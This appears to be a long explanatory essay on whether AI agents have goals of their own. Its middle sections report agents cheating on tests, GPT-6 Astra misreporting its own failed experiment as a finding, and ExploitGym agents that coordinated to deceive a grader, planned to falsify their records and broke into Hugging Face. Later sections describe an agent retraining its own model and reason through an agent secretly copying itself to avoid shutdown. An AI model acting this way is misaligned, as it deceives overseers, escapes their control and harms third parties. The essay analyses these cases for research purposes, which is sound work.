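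Models' scores on one test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench. A straight line fitted to the scores would therefore account for about 90% of the variation between models, which is the square of the correlation. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8, so a line would account for more than 64%.

These preliminary results fit Soares's claim that the two abilities go together, but they are weak evidence about whether models want things. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a translation test might also correlate well with SWE-bench. The tests also measure whether a model can persist at a goal someone has just given it, and a model with no lasting goals might do that well.

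To find out where a goal comes from, researchers need a different experiment. They change the instructions, or what the model has learned about its grader, and check whether the behaviour changes too, as in the study of o3's broken promises.

### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are difficult partly because each added step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ.

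| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A small improvement in an agent's success rate on each step, from 99% to 99.9%, raises its success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. This compounding of errors is one reason early agents such as AutoGPT so often got stuck.

In practice, mistakes are often fixable. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of its steps end in a fatal error, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. Training agents to finish longer tasks is therefore also likely to train them to notice when something has gone wrong and get back on course, which is what Soares meant by wanting.

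METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, not how long the agent runs. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can check the result.

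METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8, which gives horizons of roughly 9 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

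If GPT-5 had had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes instead of 25. The difference suggests that some tasks are much harder for it than others of the same length. METR found this directly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More persistence might help with the tasks that had mixed results, but repeated failure on the same task looks more like a missing skill.

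### How long the tasks have become

As of January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model's successor, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks for a precise estimate. Of the 228 tasks in its January collection, 31 took a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those.

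METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little less than fourfold a year from 2019 to 2025.

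Long tasks have also become harder to score because agents cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods. In one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

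| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of ability. But the gap between 11 and 270 hours is evidence about what the model was pursuing, because on many of the long tasks it reached a passing score by a method the task didn't allow. If the model had only tried to follow its instructions, the gap would be much smaller. METR adds that the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the gap doesn't measure a fixed trait of the model.

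### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret piece of data as proof. The tasks were all meant to be possible, but the test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. (Words like "believed" below refer to what the agents wrote in that reasoning and how they acted on it.)

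OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But some agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in an internal system that they all used to install software. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret data for any task. But they had read the research paper about the test and believed that a grader would examine their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have submitted the data and got a perfect score. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected, looking for ways to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere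 with the grading.

One agent became a coordinator after taking over the notes of the agent that had started the board. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active, and many of the recipients passed work on to others. Some agents agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, to get information for the rest. Others acted as recruiters and looked for agents with little budget left. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had no score left to lose and that the experiment would save hundreds of others.

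The attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, grew out of these projects. The agents were looking for records of other runs of the test that might show how the grader worked. METR concluded that they mainly sought this information, not solutions to their tasks. On 10 July an agent found working login details that someone had left exposed online. The next day another discovery gave the agents deeper access, and hundreds of them dropped other projects to join in. About 700 took part in all, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. They reached private databases and code.

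The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Those that joined did so because they believed it would help the shared effort to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one concluded that the activity was malicious and refused. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had not found a general way past the grader they imagined.

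The numbers of agents and messages are more certain than the account of the agents' motives. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The investigators found that its summaries often reflected the point of view of the agent being described, so they may make the agents seem better coordinated or better intentioned than they were.

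### The same kind of agent in an office

An agent that will work for days to deceive a grader may still not be a good employee. The research group Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand over the task. In October, the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

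Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November and again found that none met the standard on any task. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. The result therefore applies only to work that models couldn't already do reliably.

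An agent that scores 65% may have done less than two thirds of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and someone still has to find and fix every mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

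This mistake helps to explain the contrast with July. An agent can correct an error only if it detects the error. The ExploitGym agents had a clear criterion for success and could usually check whether an attempt to get into a system had worked, whereas GPT-6 Astra received no sign that its experiment was broken.

METR's update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show limits on how far today's agents can pursue goals that require judgement. They don't show that the agents lack goals, since a person can have poor judgement and still strongly want something.

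### Three readings of the agents' behaviour

**Goals of their own.** Nearly everything the agents did on the board led back to passing the test, which is evidence against their having goals that didn't depend on the task. Such goals would, however, explain why they broke their instructions and why some kept working after their own scores were lost. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's target programs. When the agents it had sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. An agent that wanted power for itself would have had reason to keep its access to Hugging Face anyway. Whenever METR saw agents write about falsifying their records, the purpose was to fool the automated grader, not people.

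The explanation that the agents pursued the task's goal too far fits better, but it needs a correction. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail, so the agents were pursuing a passing score rather than carrying out their orders too enthusiastically. Doing the task normally earns a passing score, but this task was impossible. Soares had predicted this kind of mismatch, and the o3 experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can produce it. The sacrifices for other agents are harder to explain, because they did not help the score of the agent that made them. A researcher told METR that the agents had trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain the sacrifices.

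**Imitation of agents in text.** Next-token training teaches a model to simulate characters, and parts of the transcripts read like a heist film. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". An agent whose context is full of messages from excited hackers is likely to write like one too. This could explain why newcomers joined so quickly and spoke of a collective. It explains less well why cheating varies so much between models that have learned from broadly similar human writing, or why o3 became more sensitive to its grader during reinforcement learning. Even if the agents were only imitating hackers, the damage to Hugging Face would be the same.

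The best-supported view is that training gave the agents a tendency to seek passing scores, that this tendency led them to cheat when the tasks were impossible, and that the messages on the board then led more agents to join in. This counts as pursuing a goal in Soares's sense, but it is much weaker evidence of a goal that would persist in an unrelated task.

Researchers could test this by copying an agent's transcript up to the moment it finds the message board, changing one thing, and running the agent many times from there.

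| Change | If the agent has goals of its own | If it is pursuing a passing score | If it is imitating characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that every agent's score is final | It still tries to get into other systems | It mostly stops | It continues while the text still reads like a heist |
| The messages contain the same facts in dull official prose | Little changes | Little changes | Far fewer agents join |
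| It has an unrelated task and the same chance to break in | It seeks the same things as before | It breaks in only if that would help it pass | Its behaviour depends on the story the text suggests |

The most informative change would be to make every score final. In July, agents with no hope of passing could still help others pass, so their persistence doesn't show what they would have done with no scores at stake. Researchers could also run versions of the model saved at different points in its training. If its readiness to join an attack grew during reinforcement learning, that would be evidence against pure imitation as the explanation.

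The Decoder reports that METR has called for incident investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. The scope of the July investigation didn't include that question. The investigators also couldn't run new experiments on the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. GPT-5.6 Sol is public, so outside researchers could try the same changes on it with a simulated message board.

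## Does autonomy require learning in real time?

During the Hugging Face attack, the agents learned a great deal from one another's messages in a few days, though nothing they discovered changed their weights. Some philosophers and AI researchers think autonomy requires lasting learning. Whether this counts depends on what they mean by learning, since a system built around a language model can benefit from experience in several different ways.

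### An assistant's first month

A tile importer uses an AI assistant to check suppliers' invoices. On the first morning, the assistant questions an invoice from a supplier called Rossi because the total looks too low. Ana, the office manager, explains that Rossi always quotes prices before tax.

For the rest of that conversation, the assistant handles Rossi's invoices correctly, because Ana's exact words are in its context and the model can draw on them. This kind of learning is fast, since one correction is often enough. But what the assistant learned is lost when the conversation ends, or sooner if the software summarises a long conversation and leaves Rossi out.

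The assistant can keep the lesson for Tuesday by writing "Rossi: prices exclude tax" in a file that the software adds to the context every morning. By the end of the month, the file might have 200 such lines and point to longer documents that the assistant can search. Ana can read the file and correct or delete any line. But the file contains only what somebody thought to write down. After a month, a human clerk would also have a sense of which invoices look odd that they might struggle to put into words.

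Each evening, the software could instead adjust the model's weights to make the day's corrected answers more likely, as in training. The lessons would take up no room in the context, and many small corrections might add up to something like the clerk's feel for an odd invoice. But Ana could no longer look up or delete the lesson about Rossi, and the adjustment might make the model worse at something else. It would also cost more, because one set of weights normally serves many customers and the tile company would need its own.

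On the 28th, the developer replaces the model with a newer version, retrained on more data. The new version is better at reading invoices in general, but it has no information about Rossi unless Ana's conversation was in the training data. If the company kept the notes, the new model can use them immediately. The company loses any changes it made to the old model's weights and would have to train them into the new one.

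### Why new lessons damage old ones

Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new, because the same weights store both. Researchers first observed this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer.

A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show how it happens. This one predicts how many days a customer has to pay:

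days = a + b × (1 if the customer is Brandt, otherwise 0)

At first a is 30 and b is 0, so the model predicts 30 days for everyone. This is right for every customer except Brandt, who gets 60. The company then trains the model on Brandt's invoices alone. The prediction is 30 days too low, and both weights affect it equally, so training raises both by the same amount until the error disappears, at a = 45 and b = 15. The model is now right about Brandt but predicts 45 days for everyone else.

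If the training data includes other customers' invoices too, only a = 30 and b = 30 fits all of it. Developers of large models similarly mix old data with new, which means keeping the old data and paying to train on it again. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation, which is like fixing a at 30 in the example and training only b. Low-rank adaptation works well for small changes, but as Transformer points out, it can't handle larger changes in skill.

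### Experiments with sequences of tasks

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways for a model to learn a sequence of tasks, mostly using a small model called Qwen3-8B. Two of them left the weights alone and improved the model's written instructions or notes. Four updated all the weights, either by training on examples or by reinforcement learning. The other two compressed text into a small add-on or changed a few weights temporarily for each input. The researchers measured forgetting with this formula:

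backward transfer = average over earlier tasks of (score at the end − score just after learning the task)

If a model scores 70% on a task just after learning it and 50% at the end of training, its backward transfer on that task is −20 points.

In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. A method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt improved the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all that gain during the biology stage. So learning stored in written instructions can also be lost when a new version replaces the old one. Only self-distillation finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three tasks. It updates the weights while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers.

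Another experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that hadn't. Self-distillation didn't learn the new facts, but it didn't reduce accuracy on the unchanged ones either. In the first analysis, its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, but many of the "changes" were only reformatting. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Reinforcement learning did slightly better, scoring about 0.22 on the last batch of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

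The researchers also had the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predict whether each company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. With self-distillation, the model was right about 62% of the time on later years. This is weak evidence, because near the end of the sequence only one or two later years were left to test on, with 50 reports each. Random guessing would get at least 31 out of 50 (62%) right about 6% of the time.

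In the most realistic experiment, agents carried out linked steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Notes from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training Qwen3-8B on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success from zero to 40%, although this is more like studying an expert's work than learning on the job. Both gains shrank as the tasks got longer, and at ten steps the trained model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

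The researchers concluded that no single method suits every kind of change, and that prompts and notes alone are usually not enough. The second conclusion may not apply to the leading models, because Qwen3-8B is small and was tested without step-by-step reasoning, which probably made it worse at using notes.

Combining notes with weight updates looks more promising. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternate between quickly improving a set of prompts and slowly updating the weights by reinforcement learning. In each cycle, another model reads the text of recent attempts, including the errors, and suggests better prompts. The main model then trains for six steps using four or eight of the best ones. Because the prompts hold much of what is specific to the task, the weights have to change less.

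This method needed a third as many training steps as reinforcement learning alone to reach the same score on two kinds of task, and about 70% as many in mathematics. It also left the model better able to learn something else afterwards. The table shows scores on a new task, either checking claims against several documents or predicting a program's output, after training on an earlier one.

| Earlier task, then new task | Reinforcement learning alone | Prompts and weights together |
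|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then checking claims | About 0% | Close to a model with no earlier training |
| Physics, then checking claims | 19.9% | 24.2% |
| Checking claims, then predicting output | 21.1% | 39.8% |

In the last row, both versions started at 18.5%, so reinforcement learning alone had almost stopped working by the second task. But the researchers chose the tasks, supplied automatic scores and decided when to switch between them. An assistant at the tile company would have to work out for itself which of the day's events were worth learning from.

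*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) also supports combining methods. Across four benchmarks, learning in context gave the largest gain of any single method, and adding reinforcement learning gave the best results overall.

### Models that change while they run

Several research systems already update their weights during use. Google's Titans has a small memory module that adjusts its own weights when the text contains something surprising. Its successor, Hope, has layers that update at different speeds. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of the first language while learning the second, but a version with three update speeds kept nearly all of it. The model had about eight billion weights, far fewer than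 the leading models have.

Updating a model during a task can also go wrong. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on their own recent text as they worked. A stuck agent keeps producing similar text, and training on it can make the agent more stuck. The researchers therefore gave less weight to repeated phrases. Success rates rose by up to 5 percentage points, but the running cost nearly doubled. The gains came mostly on tasks the model could already do but tended to lose track of, so the agents were keeping their skills rather than acquiring new ones.

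In late November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discussed a model that can edit its own 27 billion weights. In the test, the model had to repair a damaged version of itself. Downes thought people might come to see the work as a turning point. As of early December 2026, no leading model appears to update its weights while people use it.

### Patel's video editor

The best-known argument that the inability to learn in real time holds AI back comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with tasks like tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten. He argued that a human editor might start no better, but would notice what the audience liked and improve over six months.

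Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. Each student is then sent away, and the next gets written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He found that models picked up his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

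Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people may also learn at work through something like reinforcement learning, by noticing what went well and adjusting. On this view, AI differs from people only in degree, because it is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples. Greenblatt also thought that AI faced other obstacles in most useful tasks. Epoch AI's tests support this. GPT-6 Astra's experiment with answer lengths failed because of a mistake of judgement, and a better memory of the office would not obviously have prevented it.

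The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with much of the essay but gave even odds that AI would learn this way by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research and solve the problem sooner. Patel has since moved towards this view. In December 2025 he still thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

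Patel has not withdrawn his original complaint. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". He now thinks this matters less for AI research, where a program can often measure success, for example by checking how well a new model predicts text it hasn't trained on. An AI good at this narrow work could then help to build one that learns more as people do. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, reports Patel saying in early December that AI had not yet automated any white-collar jobs from end to end, but was probably only a year or two from starting to.

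### The case for long context and good notes

Others think models may never need to change their weights while in use. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up current systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

This is plausible given the amount of text involved. If the invoice assistant has a context of a million tokens and reserves half for the day's work, the other half can hold 2,000 tokens of permanent notes from each of 250 working days, or about a year. It can keep anything longer in files, which it can read far faster than a person could. Before the year is over, the developer will probably have released a better model, which can shorten the old notes and continue from there.

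Developers can also train models to take better notes. They can have one copy of a model do a task and write down what it learned, then give the notes to a fresh copy and score that copy's work on similar tasks. Using this score to reward the notes makes the model more likely to write notes that help.

The main difficulty is that some knowledge is hard to write down, as in Patel's saxophone example. Summaries can also leave out the reasons for a decision, which Patel found sometimes led Claude Code to undo an improvement they had worked hard on together. A second problem is that learning in context may mostly recombine ideas the model already has, while changing the weights might let it form new ones.

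A frozen model's disadvantage therefore depends on the job. Most of what an invoice clerk learns in a month would fit in a file, but much of what a video editor learns probably would not. Learning on the job would make AI considerably more useful for work like video editing, and it may be the only way for AI to match a person at such work.

Autonomy depends less on learning in real time. An agent with frozen weights can act without approval and choose its own subgoals, as the July agents did. Even autonomy in the strong sense, which requires goals of one's own, doesn't clearly depend on learning during use, since people who can no longer form new memories still want things. If training has already put a goal into the weights, freezing them preserves it, while further learning might weaken or replace it.

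### What happens to safety tests

Frozen weights assure developers and regulators that the model people use in June is the same one testers examined in March. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary programming assistant to explain how continual learning would remove this assurance. Much the same could happen at the tile company.

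Suppose testers find in March that the invoice assistant refuses to send money to a new bank account until someone confirms the change by phone. Employees sometimes object that they are in a hurry and know the supplier, and they are nearly always telling the truth. If the software updates the assistant's weights to make users more satisfied, the assistant will gradually refuse less often. By June it may pay a fraudster it would have refused in March, even though nobody has attacked it.

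Forgetting could have the same effect, since what makes a model refuse requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. The damage would also be hard to undo. Ana can delete a bad line from the notes, but there is no reliable way to remove one bad lesson from the weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several remedies, none of them fully developed. Developers could log what a model learns, keep its safety behaviour in a part that doesn't change, or let regulators monitor it continuously. They could also limit how far the model may drift from the version that testers approved, and test it again when it exceeds that limit. However, the model may learn from repeated tests how to pass them.

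Drift is also hard to measure in a way that catches the changes that matter. Tiwari and colleagues used a standard measure that compares the probabilities two models give to the same outputs:

drift = Σ p(new) × ln(p(new) / p(old))

By this measure, their combined method changed the model up to 70% less than reinforcement learning did. But suppose a model refuses 99% of one kind of dangerous request when tested, and only 10% a few months later. If we count only whether it refuses or complies, the drift on those requests is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01), or about 3.8, which is very large. If such requests make up one in 10,000 and nothing else has changed, the average drift is only 0.0004. The change would stay within a limit on average drift, so testers would still have to check for particular dangerous behaviours.

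Frozen weights don't guarantee safe behaviour either, because what an agent does also depends on its context, as the July attack showed. An assistant with a month of notes can behave differently from how it did when testers examined it with an empty file, though people can read and reset the notes. Keeping the weights frozen also requires denying agents the means to change them. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes experiments in which a programming agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model it was running on without being told to.

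## Does autonomy require lasting motives and a fitness function?

An agent with frozen weights can pursue a goal, but something has to supply that goal. Evolution gave people hunger, fear and curiosity, which motivate them without anyone's prompting. Language models have no such evolutionary history. Heylighen (2026) concludes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have no drive to preserve themselves or dominate others, and that people shouldn't worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate them.

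Whether this follows depends on how training or evolution produces motives. Both use a kind of scoring, and the score is easy to confuse with the resulting system's motives.

### Loss, reward, fitness and goals

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains reinforcement learning with the example of a company that trains a robot to clean houses. Four things could seem to be what the robot "wants".

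| | What it is | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The size of a model's error against a known answer | How badly it predicts the next movement in videos of people cleaning |
| Reward | A score for what the system itself did | Points for putting a mug in the sink, and a penalty for breaking it |
| Fitness | How many copies or successors a variant leaves | The company tries twenty versions and bases next year's robot on the one that sells best |
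| Goal | A state that the system represents and uses to choose actions | An internal picture of a tidy room, which it compares with the view from its camera |

A fitness function is the rule that determines which variants leave copies. Nobody writes this rule in nature, but programmers can write one, for example by having software keep the ten variants with the highest test scores.

Loss, reward and fitness shape the robot from outside, and a finished robot can work in a kitchen without them. Unlike these, a goal would be part of the robot itself, but the robot may not have one.

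The reward can also differ from what the designer had in mind. A designer who wants a clean house might reward the robot for leaving little clutter in view, and the robot might then hide things under tables or in the wrong cabinets. This is called reward gaming, and Dharna and colleagues argue that it remains a problem even with large models trained on internet data.

Even a robot that pushes toys under the sofa may not have a high score as its goal. It might represent a clear floor as its goal, or just have a habit of pushing toys towards the sofa. All three kinds of robot would earn the same reward in training, but researchers could tell them apart by changing the situation. If they removed the sofa, a robot with only the habit would push the toys to where the sofa used to be, while one that wanted a clear floor would look for a cupboard to put them in. One that wanted a high score would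 stop tidying once it learned that nobody was scoring. The experiments that changed o3's beliefs about its grader used the same method.

### What selection for offspring produced

Soares's example of birth control showed that people don't simply pursue what evolution selected them for, which is leaving descendants. Heylighen explains why with an idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who called senses and feelings "vicarious selectors", meaning stand-ins for natural selection. An animal can't learn from a fatal poisoning, but if it finds bitter berries disgusting, it will spit them out before they kill it. Pain, thirst and fear work in a similar way. More complex animals can also imagine the pain of walking into a thorn bush and go round it. Heylighen points out that these selectors work side by side and never add up to a single score for fitness.

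A motive that stands in for reproductive fitness is reliable only in conditions like those in which it evolved. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of people's appetite for sugar and fat, which leads to obesity where food is plentiful. Many people want children, but very few want as many as possible. So selection for offspring gave people strong and lasting motives, but mostly for things other than having offspring.

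This counts against part of Heylighen's argument. He reasons that developers and users select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive, and that nothing in its training would produce a desire for power. But his account of taste shows that selecting for one thing can produce a motive for another. A model selected for pleasing its users may have learned to pursue something else that coincided with pleasing them during training. His stronger point is that AI has not had to compete for food and survival, which removes one reason to expect a survival instinct.

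### Motives that nobody has to restate

Thirst is a self-sustaining motive because its cause keeps coming back. An animal loses water all day, so it becomes thirsty, looks for water and drinks, and later becomes thirsty again. Heylighen contrasts this with a model in a data centre. If the power fails, the model just stops, and the staff restore the supply. In his view, a model can set itself subgoals, but only to serve a goal that a user gave it.

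The same cycle doesn't need a living body. Suppose a language-model agent has a bank account that pays for its server, and software starts the agent every hour with the instruction to keep the balance above €50. When the server bill brings the balance close to €50, the agent looks for paid work. Once it has earned enough, it does nothing until the money runs low again. This works much like thirst, though one difference is that the owner can delete the instruction.

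Curiosity can keep a system active without any need to satisfy. Programmers can build it in by rewarding a system for getting better at predicting what it observes:

reward = prediction error before exploring − prediction error afterwards

Oliveira and colleagues proposed a reward for their self-motivated system, built around a language model, based on how much its prediction error falls. Suppose a robot with this sort of reward explores a flat. An hour in the kitchen reduces its error from 40% to 25%, which earns 15 points. An hour in the familiar hallway leaves the error at 5% and earns nothing. Once the kitchen is familiar too, the robot stops earning points there and moves on. An hour in front of a television showing static also earns nothing, because static never becomes predictable. If the programmers had rewarded the error itself, the robot might watch static forever.

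The programmers chose the rule, but nobody has to tell the robot where to go next. If the programmers freeze its weights and stop the scoring, it may keep exploring, much as a language model may keep a tendency it learned in reinforcement learning.

### Agents with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested what language-model agents do without an assignment. Szeider ran six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, three times each. The agents could only save notes and send messages to a human operator. Szeider told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's final response in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next.

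In seven of the 18 runs, the agents gave themselves projects. One o3 agent studied how ants find routes by following scent trails and invented a "negative" scent to mark bad routes. It wrote a program to test the idea and couldn't run it, but found four bugs by working through the code. In another four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes instead. In the remaining seven, the agents mostly wrote philosophy about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

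These results are weak evidence of self-sustaining motives. The software started every cycle, so the agents never had to keep themselves going, and they could not end the run. The prompt also described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and required them to choose what to explore, which is close to giving them a task. A better test would use more neutral instructions and let the agents stop.

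The consistent differences between models suggest that training gave them different habits. But Szeider's settings made the models pick the most likely token nearly every time, which tends to make repeated runs similar, though xAI's Grok 4 still showed a different pattern in each run. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the training data rather than real self-awareness.

No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, although ten cycles is short and the agents had no tools for running themselves elsewhere.

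### How a task can give reasons to stay switched on

An agent may not need a survival instinct to avoid being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Staying in operation is an instrumental goal, meaning that it helps an agent achieve almost any other goal.

Suppose an agent has until Friday to move a company's records to a new database. If it runs all week, it has a 90% chance of finishing, but there is a 20% chance that somebody will shut it down first. Its overall chance is therefore

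0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

If the agent secretly copies itself to a second server, a shutdown no longer matters, and its chance of completing the task goes back up to 90%. An agent that always takes the action most likely to complete the task will therefore make the copy. Once it has moved the records, it no longer has a reason to survive. But if its task is to keep the database running, it always has that reason, so a task with no end can have the same effect as a lasting motive.

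The argument assumes that the agent can work out what a shutdown would do to its task, and that it puts finishing the task above any rule against copying itself. The second assumption isn't true of every agent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke their instructions to get a passing score. In tests, some language models have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, though how often depends a lot on the wording of their instructions.

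The philosopher Maarten Boudry finds the argument weak and speculative. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence automatically brings a desire for power. But a chess program considers only positions on the board, so it can't take a shutdown into account. An agent that manages servers can easily work out that its job will stop if its own server shuts down.

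Heylighen objects that the real world has too many possible outcomes for any computer to calculate which actions best serve a goal. His objection rules out a perfect maximiser, but the database agent only has to make one ordinary inference about one server.

### Selection without any motive

Undesirable behaviour can also spread without any AI pursuing a goal. Suppose two versions of an office assistant start out equally common, and people copy version B 10% more often than version A each round. After n rounds there are 1.1ⁿ copies of B for each copy of A.

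| Rounds | Copies of B for each copy of A |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 117 |
| 100 | 13,781 |

Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one that is easy to deactivate and another that is tightly integrated into an organisation's daily work, and notes that people are much more likely to deactivate the first. The second may last simply because it is harder to remove, even if it doesn't want copies of itself.

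Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape AI because AI development meets three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- variation: AI systems differ from one another;
- retention: new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate them;
- differential fitness: some kinds of system spread faster than others.

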